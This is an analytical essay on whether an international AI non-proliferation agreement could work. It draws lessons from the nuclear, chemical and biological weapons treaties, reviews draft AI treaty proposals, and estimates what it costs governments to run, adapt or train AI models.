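# Can an AI non-proliferation agreement work when most governments could build their own AI systems?

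## What would an AI non-proliferation agreement forbid, and to whom?

An AI non-proliferation agreement between states would limit who may build, obtain or pass on AI systems above a stated level. No such agreement is in force, but researchers have drafted several. Many of the drafts borrow from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970. The comparison is common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI.

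1. Nuclear weapons stayed rare because few states could afford them.
2. Many governments can afford to build advanced AI.
3. One holdout, meaning a state that openly stays outside an agreement, is enough to defeat it.
4. Therefore no AI non-proliferation agreement can work.

Premise 1 responds to the NPT, the precedent that anyone proposing an AI treaty will cite. The objector attributes the NPT's apparent success to the expense of building a bomb. Premises 2 and 3 must then support the conclusion, but they are not enough on their own. Even if many governments could build advanced AI, the objector must also assume that at least one of them would stay out of the agreement and build it, and that nobody could stop it. Later sections test each premise and this unstated assumption. But what would count as "defeat" depends on what the agreement was supposed to prevent, and proposals described as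 non-proliferation differ considerably on that.

### How developers build and copy an AI model

A modern AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which a comparatively short program uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers set the weights through training. They start with more or less arbitrary values. Then, over a vast number of rounds, they run the model on text and other data, measure how far each output is from its target, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. The total quantity of data is enormous. Training usually has two stages: pre-training on broad data, then post-training, which adapts the model to particular tasks such as following instructions. Running the finished model does not change its weights.

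Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers train models on AI chips, specialised processors that perform many operations at once. Writers on the subject often measure computing capacity in Nvidia H100s, a chip that performs about 989 trillion operations a second. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, at 3×10^24 FLOP. A single H100 at full speed would need about 96 years to do that. Developers of frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given date, therefore run thousands of chips together. This is the main reason treaty drafters take an interest in chips, which are expensive, specialised and bulky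 in such quantities.

Once a model is trained, its weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without paying to train it. Some companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. An agreement can therefore restrict training models, possessing chips or passing on weights, but a rule against one of these does little to limit the others.

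### The nuclear bargain

The nuclear precedent is the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. These five promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. All the other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and the treaty requires only them to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that nuclear material in civil use stays there. In exchange, every member keeps the right to civil nuclear power, members able to help others with it agree to do so, and all members commit to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.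 Any member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has 191 parties. India, Israel and Pakistan built nuclear weapons without ever joining, and North Korea built them after joining and then leaving. In May 2026 the members failed to agree on a closing document for the third review conference in a row, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The treaty remains in force, whether or not it is what kept the number of nuclear powers low. Holdouts and disputes among members would therefore not by themselves show that an AI agreement had failed.

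### A two-tier deal

The most literal translation of the NPT would let the leading AI countries keep their advanced systems but forbid all other countries to train or obtain models above an agreed level. The leading countries could not supply others with such models, or with the means to make them unless their use was monitored. The NPT's five nuclear powers also promise not to transfer weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", and publishing a model's weights transfers them to everyone. A leading country that accepted an equivalent clause would therefore have to stop its own companies from releasing open-weight models above the agreed level.

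Several existing proposals are of this kind. Hatz describes one called "Chips for Peace", which O'Keefe proposed in 2024 and modeled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Participants would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and jointly restrict the supply of essential inputs, above all chips, to non-participants. The scheme is somewhat more open than the NPT because a state's treatment depends on whether it takes part, not on a fixed date, but it still relies on a group of technologically advanced states.

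The followers give up the most, because they can't build a frontier model of their own and have to trust the leaders to give them access. The leaders forgo some exports and open releases but can otherwise keep building as fast as they like, unless they also regulate themselves. A pure two-tier deal may be enough for someone who worries mainly about terrorists or hostile governments getting dangerous models, but it doesn't reduce the risk that one of the leaders loses control of a superintelligence (AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, which does not exist today).

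Another problem is unfairness, which critics have also complained of in the nuclear regime. Hatz recounts how the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to place all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues believe the Soviets did so because the plan looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They argue that the NPT became possible only later, when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both stood to gain from limiting the further spread of nuclear weapons.

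A two-tier deal fails gradually. If its purpose is to keep the number of builders small, each additional builder weakens it, but restraint by the others is still worth having. Premise 3 looks weak when applied to such a deal, unless the newcomer's system is so powerful that the number of builders no longer matters.

### A cap on everyone

Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon. Under their draft agreement of November 2025, every party would therefore promise not to develop superintelligence, with no exemption for a privileged group. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft uses training compute as a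 stand-in. Unauthorised work beyond the compute limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, only methods from an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
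| Further training of an already trained model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

A second rule, about chips, helps enforce these limits. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take around a week to reach 10^22 FLOP. At that rate, the same chips would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Breaking the ban with the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored would therefore be slow, and linking several such clusters together would itself be a violation.

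The ban's threshold is lower than the level companies had already reached. DeepSeek-V3 exceeds it threefold, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. Many of these are open-weight, so no government can recall the copies. The draft addresses this with a separate limit on further training, under which people could keep using the old models but could not substantially improve them. It would also restrict research into better training methods, because such research steadily reduces the computing needed for a given level of capability.

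The draft forbids the same things to all members but gives some of them more power over decisions. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus, and each of the two could veto the technical body's decisions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same compute thresholds, but its council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council plus ten elected states and would decide mostly by majority. A middle-sized country might well accept the cap under one of these councils and refuse it under the other.

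The leaders would sacrifice the most. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its technological lead, that industry and financial markets would bear costs, and that everyone would forgo the benefits of more capable AI. Smaller members would lose mostly future opportunities, and they would keep access to existing AI and, under supervision, to chips. Outsiders would fare worst, because the draft reserves for members the chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence, and the cap is meant to bind even states that never agreed to it.

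The agreement would fail if anyone, anywhere, built a superintelligence, which "cannot be allowed to happen even once". Scher and colleagues agree with the objector that one successful holdout would be enough to defeat the agreement, but they reject the objector's unstated assumption that members could not bring the holdout in or stop it. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the United States and China paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest actor would probably catch up in a couple of years. They also say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

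### A US–China deal that widens later

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, starts with the United States and China. It is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, decisive action by the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The deal limits how fast AI capabilities advance. The two governments first declare their computing infrastructure and halt new training runs. They then let training resume under a capability ceiling, which both sides raise at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on alignment, which means making AI reliably pursue the goals that people intend. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that, to make the deal enforceable without trust, the governments would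 take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side may audit.

Frontier companies would also have to publish their research methods, though not their best models' weights. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* quotes two reasons for withholding the weights: a covert project could use them to leap ahead, and anyone can strip the safeguards out of an open-weight model. The deal is also meant to be reversible. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its new ones in Mongolia, within reach of the rival's forces, so that the new computing power would not survive if the agreement collapsed.

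Under the plan, the United States would give up its lead and its companies would give up their secrets, while China, which is behind, would gain enforced parity. In an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, describes an agreement that would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain. Each country would regulate its own companies and could check on the others. According to Astral Codex Ten, countries that joined later would have little real voting power, and would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth.

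*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for containing almost nothing about how the parties would make decisions. The criticism seems fair, and it matters more for a moving ceiling than for a fixed one, because two rival governments would have to agree again on every change.

Plan A fails if the deal breaks down before the alignment work is done, or if a dangerous system gets through the safeguards while the deal is in force. The deal is not expected to last indefinitely. Plan A's own estimate, which Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is a roughly 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. A deal that lapsed after fifteen years could still count as a success on these terms if the alignment work had been finished by then.

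According to Astral Codex Ten, bringing in countries other than the United States and China "isn't strictly necessary" because no other country can do much with AI. This directly contradicts premise 2 and seems to conflict with MIRI's estimate that a third party would catch up with a paused United States and China in a couple of years. Astral Codex Ten and MIRI could both be right only if American and Chinese control over the chip supply is enough to keep everyone else from catching up.

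## Did cost keep most states from building nuclear, chemical and biological weapons?

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than most people who studied the question in the 1960s expected. At a news conference in March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, as Time's *Week of Mar. 29, 1963* reports. For 1975 he suggested 15 or 20, according to Real Time 1960s' *Following are some highlights from President Kennedy's news conference this evening*, though Carl Robichaud's essay for Asterisk gives the range as 15 to 25. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and his numbers described what might happen without one, so it would be a little unfair to call them a failed prediction.

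His source was a secret study that his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a month earlier. McNamara thought eight more countries might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He believed many others could follow because the cost might fall by a factor of two to five. McNamara's list is a fair test of premise 1 because he too expected cost to matter a great deal.

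Half the countries on the list built the bomb, though only China and Israel had done so by 1973. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any, although they were richer and more industrialised than most of the countries that did. Pakistan and North Korea were poor and were not on the list, but they also built the bomb. If cost had been the main obstacle, we would expect the countries that built the bomb to be mostly the richer ones.

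About two dozen countries could build nuclear weapons fairly quickly but haven't, an ability specialists call nuclear latency. Robichaud's Asterisk essay describes them as keeping it as a hedge. If none of them is among the nine countries that have nuclear weapons, only a little over a quarter of the countries able to build the bomb have it. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that "no country has resisted the temptation" to build atomic weapons once it was able to, but he was generalising from three countries. Cost might still explain why the other 160 or so countries never became capable, but most of them never tried, so it is hard to know what would have stopped them.

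### What a first bomb costs

Most of the work in building a nuclear weapon goes into producing its fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosive chain reaction. Less than one percent of natural uranium is the isotope a bomb needs, so the builder has to raise that share, usually to about 90 percent, through a process called enrichment. Alternatively, the builder can put uranium through a reactor and chemically extract the resulting plutonium, which is called reprocessing. Civil nuclear industries use both processes, and a country with an enrichment or reprocessing plant is most of the way to latency.

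The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first bombs, spent most of its money on factories for this material. Its managers paid for several production methods at once because they didn't know which would work. Managers of later programmes already knew that a bomb was possible and roughly how others had made one.

| Programme | Cost at the time | Approximate cost in 2026 dollars |
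|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, to 1945 | $2 billion | $35 billion |
| American estimate from the 1960s for a minimal programme, up to its first test | $140–180 million | $1.5–2 billion |
| South Africa | 800 million rand, about $250 million in 1993 | $0.6 billion |
| North Korea, South Korean estimate of 2012 | $1.1–1.5 billion | $1.6–2.1 billion |

These figures are rough and don't all cover the same things. South Africa's comes from President F. W. de Klerk, who disclosed the programme in 1993 and had some reason to understate it. South Korean officials were estimating the cost of North Korea's secret programme from outside, and North Korean wages are so low that a conversion into dollars means little. Pakistan has published no comparable accounts. But even if the figures for the poorer countries are several times too low, a first bomb cost them far less than it cost the United States.

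Building the bomb was still a sacrifice for Pakistan. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who led the country when its programme began, said that his people would "eat grass or leaves" if necessary. But Pakistan built the bomb, so a poor country could evidently make that sacrifice.

Premise 1 is more plausible for large arsenals. In June 1963 the American budget office estimated that the country had spent about $30 billion, give or take several billion, on nuclear weapons since the start of the Manhattan Project, according to *Memorandum from Johnson to Bundy, June 21*. The memorandum also mentions $100 billion for developing the country's strategic forces, including aircraft, airfields and training. A state that wants its weapons to survive a superpower's attack has to buy some of this too. Cost did matter in Sweden, where parts of the armed forces turned against a Swedish bomb because it would have taken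 money from aircraft and other conventional weapons.

### Why capable states held back

Control over fissile material is the explanation closest to premise 1, because it depends on the bomb being physically hard to make. Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that a state without plutonium or highly enriched uranium cannot build a weapon, and that inspectors can detect tiny traces of either. Exporters tightened their rules after India's 1974 test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. They drew up a "trigger list" of goods that they would sell only if the buyer accepted inspections, and formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their policies.

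R. Scott Kemp, in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), doubts that export controls can do what governments expect of them. His argument concerns the gas centrifuge, a cylinder that spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope collects near the wall. Each machine enriches the gas slightly, so a plant links many of them in sequence. Kemp concludes from the history of centrifuge programmes that small teams with fairly ordinary engineering skills built basic machines that worked. He thinks many developing countries could do the same without importing anything that export controls would stop. Such a plant can also be small and use little electricity, which makes it hard to find.

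If Kemp is right, supply controls delay a determined state but don't stop it, and restraint depends mainly on whether governments want the bomb. Libya is some evidence against this. It bought centrifuge parts and weapon designs from the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer, but never got a working enrichment plant. Libya had plenty of money, so it presumably lacked technical and managerial competence. Its failure helps explain why access to the technology did not spread the bomb faster, but it doesn't support the claim that cost held states back.

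Security guarantees explain why some states that could have built nuclear weapons did not. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that went without them, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its own allies. This account fits West Germany and Japan well but fits Britain and France badly, since both built nuclear weapons while belonging to NATO. However, they did so before the NPT existed and before the United States had made restraint a condition of good relations.

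Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), explain non-proliferation mainly by the superpowers' cooperation. Each superpower wanted the other's friends to stay non-nuclear, and gained more from restraining its own friends if its rival did the same. On this view the NPT worked rather like a cartel whose leading members agreed to hold back everyone else. The record supports this at least in outline, since the two superpowers negotiated the treaty together while competing over almost everything else. But their cooperation had limits, as in 1963, when American officials sounded out Moscow about joint action against China's nuclear programme and won no agreement. China tested a bomb the following year.

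Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the threat of sanctions deterred governments from starting nuclear weapons programmes. American laws of the late 1970s made the threat credible, and governments that depended on the United States knew what they would lose by starting a programme. Most of them didn't start one. The governments that did were isolated and had less to lose, so the sanctions the United States actually imposed fell on the countries least likely to give in. Pakistan and North Korea both carried on despite sanctions, but counting only the countries that were sanctioned leaves out those that were deterred. Miller tests this argument with statistics on countries between 1950 and 2000 and with studies of South Korea and Taiwan, which both gave up weapons work under American pressure.

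This seems to me the wrong place to look for a purely economic or purely political explanation.

The penalties Miller describes are costs too, but other governments chose to impose them. Those penalties had little to do with the price of uranium or centrifuges.

Military strikes have had mixed results. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Syria is not known to have rebuilt its reactor, but Iraq then pursued a larger secret programme, which inspectors did not discover until after the 1991 Gulf War.

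Robichaud, in Asterisk, suspects that a norm may have mattered more than any of this. Most governments came to see nuclear weapons as something a respectable country doesn't acquire. Regional treaties reinforced the norm by letting neighbours reassure one another. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed the earliest, the Treaty of Tlatelolco, but most had no prospect of building a bomb, so their signatures are weak evidence. Argentina and Brazil are better evidence, because they were rivals with active nuclear programmes and both stopped.

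It is hard to say how much each influence contributed, because several often applied to the same country. South Korea hosted American troops, depended on American trade and faced American threats when it tried to build a bomb in the 1970s, so its restraint is equally good evidence for security guarantees and for sanctions. In most of these explanations, governments that could have afforded the bomb decided it wasn't worth having.

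### How the treaty dealt with holdouts

Holdouts at the start do not necessarily defeat an agreement. France and China already had nuclear weapons when the NPT opened for signature in 1968, and both declined to join. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa also stayed out. Five of these eight countries joined in the 1990s, including South Africa, which dismantled its bombs before joining.

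Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty never consistently treated India, Pakistan and Israel, which still have not joined. The United States cut aid to Pakistan in 1979, resumed it when it wanted Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and cut it again in 1990. India faced export restrictions after its 1974 nuclear test and sanctions after further tests in 1998, but in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it from the ban on civil nuclear trade. The United States stopped pressing Israel in 1969, on the understanding that Israel would not announce its weapons. In each case, some members cared more about other interests than about punishing a country for staying out.

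The holdouts caused some proliferation. India's bomb gave Pakistan a strong reason to want one, and Khan's network then sold Pakistani technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. But there was no general rush to build the bomb. After India's test, American intelligence analysts listed ten countries that might build nuclear weapons, and Robichaud notes in Asterisk that only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have done so since. Egypt ratified the NPT in 1981 even though neighboring Israel already had the bomb.

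North Korea is a different sort of failure because it had joined the treaty, in 1985. Inspectors later found signs that it had extracted more plutonium than it had declared. It announced its withdrawal in March 1993, suspended the withdrawal a day before it took effect, and withdrew for good in January 2003, claiming that it had already served almost all of the required three months' notice. It tested a bomb in 2006. UN sanctions have not made it give up its weapons, but South Korea and Japan, which have the most to fear from North Korea and could build their own bombs, have so far stayed in the treaty and not built any.

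### The treaty in 2026

The latest NPT review conference broke down largely over a sentence in the final draft that said Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons (Flatoff and Kimball, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). American delegates insisted on the sentence. Iran's delegates refused it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities. The conference president then asked for agreement on improving the review procedure, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

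Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also deadlocked over a single regional issue. He concludes that review conferences should not focus on such issues. Avoiding them might produce more closing documents, but it would not settle the disputes.

The nuclear powers' half of the bargain is also in poor shape. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. The world had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures reported by Geo News. That is far fewer than at the end of the Cold War, but some nuclear powers are now adding to their stocks. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five recognised nuclear powers disagreed about disarmament at the conference but worked together to delete specific commitments to it from the draft, which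 Coe and Vaynman would presumably have expected.

Iran is the more serious test. Before the United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). With further enrichment, that would be enough for roughly ten bombs. The strikes set back Iran's ability to enrich more uranium by destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants known to be operating. But Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites, and nobody outside Iran can confirm where the uranium is (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

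A second war began in February 2026, and in September the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) referred Iran to the UN Security Council. By late November Iranian legislators had drafted bills for leaving the NPT, according to TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. The foreign ministry said the government had not decided to leave, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Иран готов выйти из ДНЯО, заявили в парламенте*. In early December an American naval blockade was still in place, and President Trump said renewed Israeli strikes would "make sense", according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

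Other governments could draw opposite lessons from the attack on Iran. They could conclude that a state that gets close to having a bomb risks being attacked, or that Iran was attacked because it hadn't finished one, while North Korea had and was left alone. Neither lesson has much to do with the cost of centrifuges, but which one prevails will probably matter more to the treaty than whether diplomats can agree on a closing document in 2031.

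### Weapons that many states could afford

Chemical and biological weapons are a more direct test of premise 1, because they are much cheaper than nuclear ones. A country with a pesticide industry has much of the equipment and expertise for making nerve agents, and a country that makes vaccines can grow dangerous microbes in large quantities. If cost were the main restraint, both kinds of weapon should be common.

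The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Nearly 190 states have joined. It has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union exploited this to run a secret weapons programme while it was a member. Part of the programme was run by Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Defectors later described the programme to Western governments, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

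As far as anyone can tell, few other states have built biological arsenals since 1975, but the treaty has no inspectors, so this is far from certain. The usual explanation is that the weapons are not very useful, because they act slowly, depend on the weather, and may infect the attacker's own side. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because its nuclear arsenal already provided a deterrent. Since most armies didn't much want biological weapons, the ban could survive even a violation as large as the Soviet one, whereas a single successful violation would defeat a cap on superintelligence.

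The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is much stricter. It has 193 members and its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which visits ordinary chemical factories as well as military sites. Eight members declared stockpiles, and the last to finish destroying its declared weapons was the United States, in 2023. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined. Members also restrict trade in certain chemicals with non-members, which gave chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites the convention, alongside the NPT, as a model for limiting the computing power available to AI developers.

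Syria shows how badly even this stricter system can fail. Its government killed hundreds of people with the nerve agent sarin near Damascus in August 2013, joined the convention that autumn under threat of American strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. International investigators later found that it had kept using sarin and chlorine. Other members suspended its voting rights in 2021, after many more people had died. Still, the deal removed most of a large arsenal from a country at civil war, and Syria's violations did not lead other members to rearm.

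Scholars disagree about why armies gave up gas. Some emphasise moral revulsion, while others think gas is a poor weapon against soldiers with masks and protective suits. Iraq found it useful against Iranian troops in the 1980s, so the second explanation can't be complete. On either account, many states could afford chemical weapons and decided not to keep them.

### Giving up a weapon and giving up an industry

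Premise 1 is therefore mostly wrong about the history. Expense probably kept many poor states from acquiring nuclear industries, and it discouraged some richer ones from wanting large arsenals. It does not explain why Pakistan has the bomb and Japan does not, or why most countries have no nerve gas. Other states also created part of the cost through the non-proliferation system. Export controls made weapons programmes slower and riskier, and sanctions threatened the rest of a country's economy.

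This somewhat weakens the case against an AI agreement, because it means that low cost alone doesn't make an agreement fail. But governments held back from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in large part because they didn't want them very much, and they have better reasons to want AI.

Nuclear warheads make no money, so only a government is likely to build one, and only by deliberate choice. Under the bargain the NPT offers, a country gives up warheads and keeps nuclear power. The chemical and biological weapons conventions similarly forbid hostile purposes and allow peaceful ones. Chlorine, for example, is legal for treating water but illegal for gassing people, so the chemical industry could support the ban without losing much business.

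The dangerous part of AI is harder to separate in this way. Companies build frontier models to sell them, often without any government deciding that they should, and the general abilities that make a model valuable to a business may also make it dangerous. A compute threshold bans models above it whatever their purpose. Governments would have to stop profitable work already under way, and the companies and investors who stood to lose money would have strong reason to lobby against the ban.

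The difference depends partly on what an agreement forbids. If a cap left existing models in use, countries would keep the benefits they already had and give up only those of more capable systems. In a two-tier deal, the followers might be able to buy access to the leaders' models, much as the NPT's members can obtain civil nuclear technology. If a government came to believe that a superintelligence would probably kill its own population, it would have no commercial reason to want one.

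After Hiroshima, most governments already knew that nuclear weapons were dangerous. Yet according to Robichaud's Asterisk essay, it took about three decades, and shocks such as India's test and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, to turn the NPT from a weak set of promises into a system that could be enforced to some degree. There might not be three decades to strengthen an AI agreement, particularly if the cost of building a dangerous AI system keeps falling.

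## Which AI systems could most governments build today, and at what cost?

Premise 2 is that many governments can afford to build advanced AI. Whether this is true depends on what counts as building. A health ministry that downloads a finished model and runs it on rented chips has an AI system. So does a company that spends several thousand times as much to train a better model than anyone has made before. Between these extremes, a government could adapt a downloaded model to its own needs, train a mid-sized model from scratch, or try to match the best existing model.

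| Undertaking | Computing needed | Cost of the computing | People | Who has done it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run an open-weight model | 8 to 24 H100s | $0.2–0.6 million a year | A few engineers | Open to almost any country |
| Adapt an open-weight model | A few dozen H100s for days or weeks | $10,000–200,000 | A small team | At least 25 government-backed projects |
| Train a mid-sized model from scratch | 500 to 4,000 chips for two or three months | $3–25 million | Dozens to a few hundred | 21 government-backed projects outside the United States and China |
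| Match the frontier | About 160,000 H100s for three months | About $1 billion | Hundreds to thousands | American companies and, some months behind, Chinese ones |
| Pass the frontier | More than that, plus years of experiments | Several billion dollars a year | Thousands | American companies |

The staff figures are order-of-magnitude guesses, since few developers publish their staff numbers. The cost figures cover only chip time, which for some of these projects is less than half of the total cost.

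### What an hour of computing costs

During training, an H100 spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips, so even a well-run project gets only about 40 percent of the chip's maximum speed, or 4×10^14 useful operations a second. At that speed, 10^24 FLOP takes about 690,000 chip-hours (10^24 ÷ (4×10^14 × 3,600)).

In mid-October 2026, renting an H100 chip cost $2.74 an hour according to an index of actual rentals, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). A training run of 10^24 FLOP therefore costs about $1.9 million at the first price and $2.5 million at the second. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows the hourly price falling from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to about $2.80 by late 2025.

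Prices have since stopped falling, and some have risen. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and chips for rent without a contract sold out. Renting Nvidia's newer B300 cost $4.55 an hour in November 2025 and $7.72 at the end of October 2026, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. A government that can afford the listed price may still have to wait behind American AI companies for chips.

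### Running a model that someone else published

To run a model, an operator has to fit its weights into the chips' memory. A.X K2, a Korean open-weight model released in August 2026, has 688 billion weights. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a compressed version that stores most weights in about four bits, or half a byte, and scores within a point of the eight-bit version. The compressed weights take up roughly 344 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one server with eight of them can hold the model. Renting that server round the clock at $2.74 per chip-hour costs about $190,000 a year.

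The largest open-weight models need more chips. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), an analysis by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. With the same compression, the weights alone would fill the memory of 18 H100s, so an operator would probably rent three eight-chip servers for a total of about $580,000 a year.

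Heavy use is cheap too. Ornn, a company that sells price data, estimates in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that running open-weight models on rented chips costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). At that rate, a government that generated a billion tokens a day would pay $120 to $350 a day. Ornn assumes that the chips are always busy, but a ministry would use its chips less at night, so its real cost would be higher.

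For this money, a government gets a model not far behind the best. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. This is an average, so the gap may be larger for particular skills, and a developer who tunes a model to well-known tests will make it look closer to the best models than it is. But even if the true gap were a year, a country with no AI researchers could run a model about as good as the best one from a year earlier.

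The gap depends on companies' technical skill and on their decisions to publish. Most strong open-weight models come from companies in China or the United States, and France's Mistral is the best-known exception. If all these companies stopped publishing, other countries would keep the models they had but would fall further behind as closed models improved. So the objector can't assume that a four-month gap would persist under an agreement that prohibited open releases above some level.

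Nobody can recall the models already published. A compressed copy of A.X K2 fits on a portable hard drive. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to researchers it had approved. Within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download, and Meta's takedown notices failed to stop them circulating. Developers who publish on purpose often also give up the legal right to recall their models. SK Telecom released A.X K2's predecessor, A.X K1, under the Apache 2.0 licence, whose terms describe the permission to copy as perpetual and irrevocable. A treaty could override a licence, but inspectors would still have to find the copies, and hard drives don't emit radiation that detectors could pick up, as nuclear material does.

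### Adapting a published model

Most governments that want a national model fine-tune someone else's open-weight model, which means they continue its training on their own language, laws or official documents. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations (FLOP) per weight for every token of data. Training a 70-billion-weight model on 10 billion extra tokens therefore takes 6 × 70 billion × 10 billion, or 4.2×10^21 FLOP. That is about 2,900 chip-hours, which costs about $8,000. Training on ten times as much text would cost about $80,000. Collecting and cleaning the text probably costs more than the computing.

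CNAS keeps an index of sovereign AI projects, which are government-backed efforts to build up a country's own computing, models or data. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, also from CNAS, lists 25 projects with a known base model, 14 of which used Meta's Llama. Almost no projects used Chinese models before 2025, but Alibaba's Qwen has since become a base for projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates. An earlier edition of the index, summarised in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, listed 40 model projects that disclosed their approach: 19 built on an open-weight model, 17 started from scratch and 4 did both.

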